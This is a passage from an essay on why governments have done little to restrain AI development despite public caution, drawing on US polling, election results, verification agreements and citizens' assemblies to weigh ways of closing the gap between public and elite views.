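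The aides were therefore right in 2024 and will probably be right again. They could also identify bills that were likely to pass. In the 2024 survey, 82% expected Congress to renew the law that funds the Federal Aviation Administration and 73% expected more money for Ukraine, and Congress passed both. But most bills fail, so a forecaster who knew nothing about AI and always predicted failure would also have been right about AI in 2024 and would probably be right again.

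The 13% is the share of aides who called a law likely, not a probability. If every aide had put the chance at 40%, none would have called it likely, and the survey result would have been 0%.

In the same 2024 survey, 63% of aides, and 55% of Republican aides, said their member of Congress considered it important to prioritise legislation on AI's risks. But about one in eight aides expected to see such a law. Some members may have called the subject important because doing so committed them to nothing. Others may have wanted different laws, or thought other bills more urgent.

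In the later survey, Republican aides were more hopeful about a federal framework than Democratic aides (18% compared with 5%). Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and many of their aides may have had in mind the White House's plan, which would have overridden state laws. Passing a federal framework could therefore have left the country with less restraint on AI than before.

### Scoring simple predictors

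A forecaster could have used five simple rules to predict these events. The majority opinion rule predicts that governments will do what most people want. The party rule predicts restraint from bodies that Democrats control but not from those that Republicans control. The industry money rule predicts that the companies' side will win. The salience rule predicts restraint only where many voters care strongly, and the China rivalry rule predicts no restraint at home. The table shows which results each rule would have forecast.

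| Predictor | Senate removes moratorium on state laws | California, New York and Illinois laws | No federal safety law | Texas permit pause | Trump refuses to slow AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Party | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Industry money | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Salience | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivalry with China | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

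No rule correctly predicts more than three of the five events. The totals can't be used to rank the rules, because a different choice of events would change them. Majority opinion predicts the wrong outcome in the two cases where the public's side needed Congress or the president to do something new. It predicts the right outcome where states could act alone, and in the Senate vote, where the public's side only had to prevent a change. This fits the general finding that opponents of new laws usually win.

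The evidence on how much the parties differ over AI is contradictory. Penta Group scored 161 candidates in the June 2026 primaries from −100 (shut AI down) to +100 (unleash it), and found averages of −31 for Democrats and +34 for Republicans. Newsweek rated sitting members and found the parties close together on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Penta Group used a single scale for all AI issues, so strong views on data centres could have widened the gap between its averages. Candidates may also exaggerate their differences during a campaign. If Newsweek is right, party should predict votes on data centres much better than votes on safety tests.

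Industry's election spending looks less successful when only competitive races are counted. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by the industry-backed group Leading the Future won seats in Congress, many of them safe, compared with 10 of the 17 supported by the pro-regulation Public First. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side supported by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a result by the following morning. Her figures combine the two industries, so they don't show the results for AI groups alone.

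Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida. He then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

Salience explains the data-centre cases well. In Wisconsin, David Crowley, a Democrat, opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent put pressure on him, then supported one and won the governorship. Their party affiliations would have suggested the opposite positions. But salience can't explain why California, New York and Illinois regulated advanced models when very few people based their vote on the subject. Legislators there may have cared about it themselves, or advocates may have persuaded them while most voters were paying no attention. Low salience seems to leave legislators free either to regulate or to hold back.

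Rivalry with China best predicted policy on the pace of AI development. Someone forecasting from it would have expected Washington to refuse to slow American developers and to try to slow Chinese ones, and both happened. After the espionage scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

Even so, a forecast based on rivalry with China would have missed the Trump administration's important decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which followed months of lobbying by Huang. By May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China, but a government that cared only about staying ahead would not have approved the sales.

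## What a gap between public and elites means for governance

When a government leaves AI development alone although most voters want more caution, its ministers may have different reasons. Some may fear China, some may have misread their voters, and others may think the voters are wrong. A measure that persuades one group might not affect the others, so anyone who wants to close the gap first needs to find out what causes it.

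### Four gaps and what could close them

In the decision model, S = P + A + R + E, any of the four terms can keep S at or below zero, and each indicates a different kind of gap between the public and elites.

| Gap | Term | Evidence for it | Measure that could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elites share the public's caution but hide it | A | They favour limits in confidence or after leaving office | Simultaneous public commitments |
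| They share it but fear rivals | R | They favour limits that would also bind rivals | Verified mutual agreements |
| They misjudge what voters want | E | Their guesses about local opinion are too low | Credible district polls |
| They disagree with the public | P | They oppose limits in confidence, even if rivals accept them | Electoral or legal pressure |

Elites who hide their caution are often waiting for one another. Soares writes that various officials in Washington share his concerns about superintelligence but lack the power to solve the problem until far more officials join them. A conditional pledge could help. Legislators would sign in confidence, and a trusted clerk would publish the names only once 60 had signed. A member who wants 40 allies before speaking publicly could sign on the first day, because her name would appear only with at least 59 others. Some American states have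 similarly agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined.

The pledge fails if somebody leaks an early list. It may even backfire if people learn that only 15 signed, because waverers then see how few allies they have. Even a full list may change little, since a signature doesn't bind anyone's vote.

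Advocates sometimes hide their worries too, which makes it easier for officials to stay silent. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, describes a joint letter that about ten civil-society groups submitted to an international consultation. Most of the groups had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, but they named no specific risk in the letter because they worried that officials who disagreed about a risk would dismiss the whole letter.

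Where elites fear rivals, a pledge among colleagues at home won't help, because the danger they see is abroad or in another company. They need an agreement that binds the rival and a way to check that the rival is keeping it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a leader gains one point by racing while her rival pauses. If inspectors catch her with probability d and the penalty costs her F points, she does better by keeping the agreement when

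d × F > 1.

With a penalty of three points, inspectors would have to catch more than a third of violations to deter them. In the assurance game, a player prefers to pause if her rival does, so inspectors only need to reassure her that the rival will pause.

Such agreements fail when cheating is easy to hide. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no routine inspections, and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Inspectors could probably find a large data centre, but they would struggle to notice a small team improving algorithms in an ordinary office.

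Countries sometimes hold back from developing a technology without any agreement to do so. Grace gives the example of human cloning and genetic modification, which countries have barely pursued even though they might gain a competitive advantage. But cloning disgusts many people, whereas officials mostly see AI as a source of wealth and military strength, so they are less likely to hold back on AI voluntarily.

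Politicians who misjudge their voters need better information. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts in May and June 2026. In every state and district, at least 70% of respondents wanted the United States to work with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, as did at least 63% of Republicans. The largest margin of error was 7.6 percentage points, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain these majorities, although volunteers from online panels may differ from other voters. Because the programme doesn't campaign for policies, its figures should be more credible to a sceptical legislator than those from an interest group's poll.

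A poll changes nothing if the legislator already knows what her voters think. She may know that three-quarters of them want a treaty and judge, correctly, that almost none will base their vote on it. She may also ignore the figures, as most legislators did in the study that followed New Mexico's successful experiment. Accurate polling can even weaken her support for restraint, for example if she thought her voters wanted a mandatory pause and learns that they would settle for safety tests.

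If elites simply disagree with the public, voters must give them a reason to act against their own judgement or find a way to bypass them. Voters can threaten to vote a legislator out, and in about half of American states they can put a law on the ballot by collecting signatures. Courts can make companies pay for the harm their models cause, which gives even a chief executive who wants to race a financial reason to be careful.

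Electoral pressure is weak while few people base their votes on AI, and it affects company leaders only through the laws that politicians pass. Lawsuits come after the harm, too late to prevent a catastrophe, and the victims must prove who caused it. A reluctant government may pass the law voters demand and then give the regulator too little money to enforce it.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

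Suppose a legislator, Evans, privately favours a pause (P = +3) but fears that China would race ahead (R = −5). The other terms are zero, so her total is −2 and she votes against a pause. A campaign group concludes that she disagrees with the public and runs advertisements attacking her. The advertisements raise A to +1, but her total only rises to −1, so she votes no again.

The advertisements also help to unseat her. Her successor, Ford, dislikes regulating AI (P = −1). The United States and China then agree on inspections, which reduces R to −2 for every legislator. Evans's total would now be +1, even without pressure from the campaign. Ford's is −3, or −2 with the same pressure. The group has lost a vote it could have had because it mistook Evans's fear of a rival for disagreement.

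The group could have avoided this by asking Evans in confidence whether she would support a pause that also bound China. Most legislatures probably contain members with each kind of gap, so one explanation won't fit every member. It makes sense to start with the few who control the timetable.

### Should the public's caution decide?

So far the aim has been to move elites towards the public, but not everyone thinks elites should move. Those who want public consent argue that a surgeon must ask the patient before a dangerous operation, and some people who build advanced AI put the chance of a disaster that would affect everyone at 10% or more. Haggstrom applies the same rule to the whole world, demanding that a solid majority of humanity agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

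The rule is hard to extend from one patient to a population. Governments build roads knowing that drivers will kill some pedestrians, and they don't ask each pedestrian for permission. A majority also can't consent for the minority it outvotes, and American voters can't consent for Kenyans. Supporters of consent can reply that a flawed vote is better than letting a handful of executives decide.

The opposing view treats representatives as trustees. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. The British Parliament acted as a trustee in 1965 when it suspended hanging for murder, although most people wanted to keep it. On AI, a trustee could argue that voters often know little about the systems they want to restrict, and that their answers to polls change with the wording of the question.

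Trustees can add that slowing AI also harms people without their consent, such as those who die waiting for a cure. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while about 500,000 people a year died of the infection worldwide, though nobody knows how many of them an earlier vaccine would have saved.

The two sides could compare these harms if they agreed on the numbers. Suppose a one-year delay to AI would cost a million lives because cures arrived later. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives on average if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than

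1 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.012%.

That threshold is easy to meet if delay gives researchers time to make AI safer. If delay has no effect on the risk, a million lives are lost for no benefit. Much of the dispute about victims is therefore about what developers and governments would do with the extra time.

The case for letting representatives act as trustees is weaker on advanced AI than it was on hanging. It assumes that representatives know more than voters, but few British MPs felt they understood AI's effects on society when YouGov asked them. It also doesn't cover company leaders, because the public never chose them as trustees. Above all, voters can normally dismiss a representative who judges badly, and Parliament can repeal a bad law, but neither remedy works after an irreversible catastrophe. Deferring to representatives is reasonable on labelling rules, but a decision that could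 kill everyone needs broader consent.

Officials also have a practical reason to listen to the public. Dreksler and colleagues warn that AI policies that ignore public opinion may lose legitimacy and become less effective. They say that not paying attention to the public may be a strategic error for technologists and policymakers, whatever their goals.

### What people think after a briefing

Trustees can fairly object that polls record opinions people formed in a few seconds. Deliberative exercises address this by giving ordinary people balanced information and time to discuss it. Exercises on AI suggest that informed people still want rules but often become more comfortable with the technology.

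*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also from the Program for Public Consultation, reports on a survey in which 1,202 American adults read a briefing with arguments for and against making companies pass a government test before anyone could use their AI for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79% supported the tests. Support for regulation can evidently survive the main objections, although the survey results are final opinions and don't show who changed their mind.

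A Deliberative Poll surveys people before and after they discuss a subject to show whether their views change. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, describes one about whether public agencies should use AI to help place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. The organisers also surveyed a control group, so the exercise probably caused the change.

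Discussion may also narrow the gap between people who know AI well and people who don't. In a forum on chatbots run with Meta, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the views of AI users and non-users generally moved towards each other. Policymakers use AI more than most people do, so discussion might reduce some of their disagreement with the public in the same way. If it did, policymakers' views would probably shift as well as the public's.

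People who become more comfortable with AI still want control over it. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in another forum used AI tools more afterwards and were positive about AI agents, but wanted transparency, consent and a say in what the agents did.

A Swiss citizens' assembly reached similar conclusions in November 2025. Forty people from French-speaking Switzerland met for four days and agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and long-term funding for research (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). In their general message, they wanted society to seize AI's opportunities but limit how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. They thought AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics.

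The organisers had written to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing and available to attend. The 40 participants were therefore probably more interested in public affairs than their neighbours. The host was an AI research centre, which may have made them more likely to propose research funding.

Most of these exercises concerned the use of AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, for example, covered Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. The exercises therefore don't show whether people would still support a slowdown after a briefing on its downsides. An assembly could test this by giving half of its groups a plan that slows only American companies and the other half a plan that also binds China.

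Organisers also have to decide which questions to give an assembly. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, supports assemblies but thinks they suit some AI questions better than others. Ordinary people seem well qualified to say how much risk is acceptable in exchange for faster cures, and less qualified to estimate the risk.

Governments can ignore what a citizens' assembly recommends. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected three immediately, and his government weakened others. Few people have demanded an assembly whose decisions would bind the government. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records a British petition for one that closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, short of the 10,000 needed for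 a government response.

### Persuading officials or putting pressure on them

Campaigners who want restraint disagree about whether to focus on officials or the public. Segerie favours officials. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI, and thinks this is the main reason they aren't worried.

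He describes persuasion as a ladder. An official first learns that serious people see a large danger, then becomes convinced of it, then works to reduce it, and finally keeps doing so even when it hurts them personally. By his count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by mid-2026, but only about three had reached the top of the ladder. Industry has had many more chances to make its case. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

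Segerie runs an organisation that does this kind of persuasion, and he warns readers to discount his argument accordingly. His estimate also rests mostly on his own meetings in Europe and at international bodies. The estimate is still plausible, because ControlAI found that most of the British parliamentarians it briefed knew little about AI.

One critic objected that public opinion can't be treated separately from elite opinion, because a worried public would force officials to take an interest. Elected officials need votes, and unelected officials answer to elected ones. Another critic, a policy advocate and former corporate lobbyist, argued that American politicians respond to money and votes, and that AI safety campaigners must win on votes because they will lose on money. On this view, an official's private beliefs matter little if neither donors nor voters support what campaigners ask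 for.

Segerie replied that public opinion reaches policymakers too weakly and slowly. Most Americans had supported regulation for some time, but the White House had largely not acted. His organisation helped produce a French video on superintelligence that got five million views, but its policy successes came from face-to-face conversations. He also credited more of the progress to individual legislators, such as Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, than to public concern.

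His examples support him only in part. California's governor vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, so one committed legislator was not enough. Public pressure can also work quickly when people care about an issue, as it did in 2026 when governors turned against data centres. The weak link between opinion and policy that Segerie describes results mostly from low salience, which campaigners might be able to change.

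It is also unclear how much a conversation achieves. Segerie cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. He concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. ControlAI's meetings often led to a signed statement, but signing one is easier than changing a settled belief.

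Campaigners also disagree about the message. Soares thinks they should talk plainly about extinction, because listeners notice when someone steers them towards a secondary worry, and because measures against deepfakes or terrorists wouldn't stop superintelligence. One reader of Segerie's essay had never persuaded a political operative with arguments about losing control of AI, but succeeded by describing a terrorist group that uses AI to make a virus. The former lobbyist reported an experiment on about 3,500 people in which reading about AI-enabled warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did.

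The indirect approach may win more allies, but they may support a different policy. For example, an official who fears terrorists could support checks on who uses a model and still want American companies to build more powerful models as fast as possible.

Whether persuasion or pressure works better depends on why elites disagree with the public. Persuasion suits officials who haven't thought about the danger or who disagree about the facts. It is unlikely to move someone whose donors or shares depend on fast development, and a president who already knows the arguments but fears losing to China needs reassurance about that instead. The evidence favours persuasion for ordinary legislators, many of whom know little about AI, but there is much less evidence about heads of government and company leaders.

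Whichever approach succeeds, somebody must have a workable law ready, because a frightened legislature without a good draft may pass a bad law. A commenter on *Our current big stupid*, a post about preparing for wider agreement, complains that AI governance researchers seldom plan for a time when concern and political will are much greater.

### How long one-sided restraint lasts

Restraint that elites adopt without much public interest is easy to undo. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and he had little reason to fear voters' reaction because few had heard of it.

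Rules that lack support from the people who must carry them out can weaken before they take effect. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in 2024 but publicly expressed reservations. StateScoop reports that the law attracted criticism for its sweeping requirements. According to GovTech, the legislature then postponed enforcement from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

In March a working group that included consumer advocates and the technology industry agreed on a revision. Senator Rodriguez, a sponsor of the original law, said he wanted the new version to be enforceable and to let consumers correct mistakes (Birkeland, 2026, *AI policy group makes recommendations*). The legislature replaced the act with the lighter version in May, so the original never took effect. The public support for AI regulation found in polls was not enough to save the original's testing requirements,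 which most voters had probably never heard of.

The legal form of a restriction also affects how long it survives. A president acting alone can cancel an executive order, but only Congress can repeal a federal statute, so the obstacles that make an AI law hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. If the law has an expiry date, those obstacles help its opponents instead, because they only have to block the renewal.

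A law restraining AI would be better protected with support from both parties, and the public could provide that support. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But if one party makes restraint its own cause, the other party's supporters may turn against it, and the law will then be at risk whenever power changes hands.

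Foreign governments would notice that danger. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A Chinese leader considering a mutual pause would have to ask whether the next American president would keep to it. Inspectors couldn't answer that question, because they can check only what a country is doing now.
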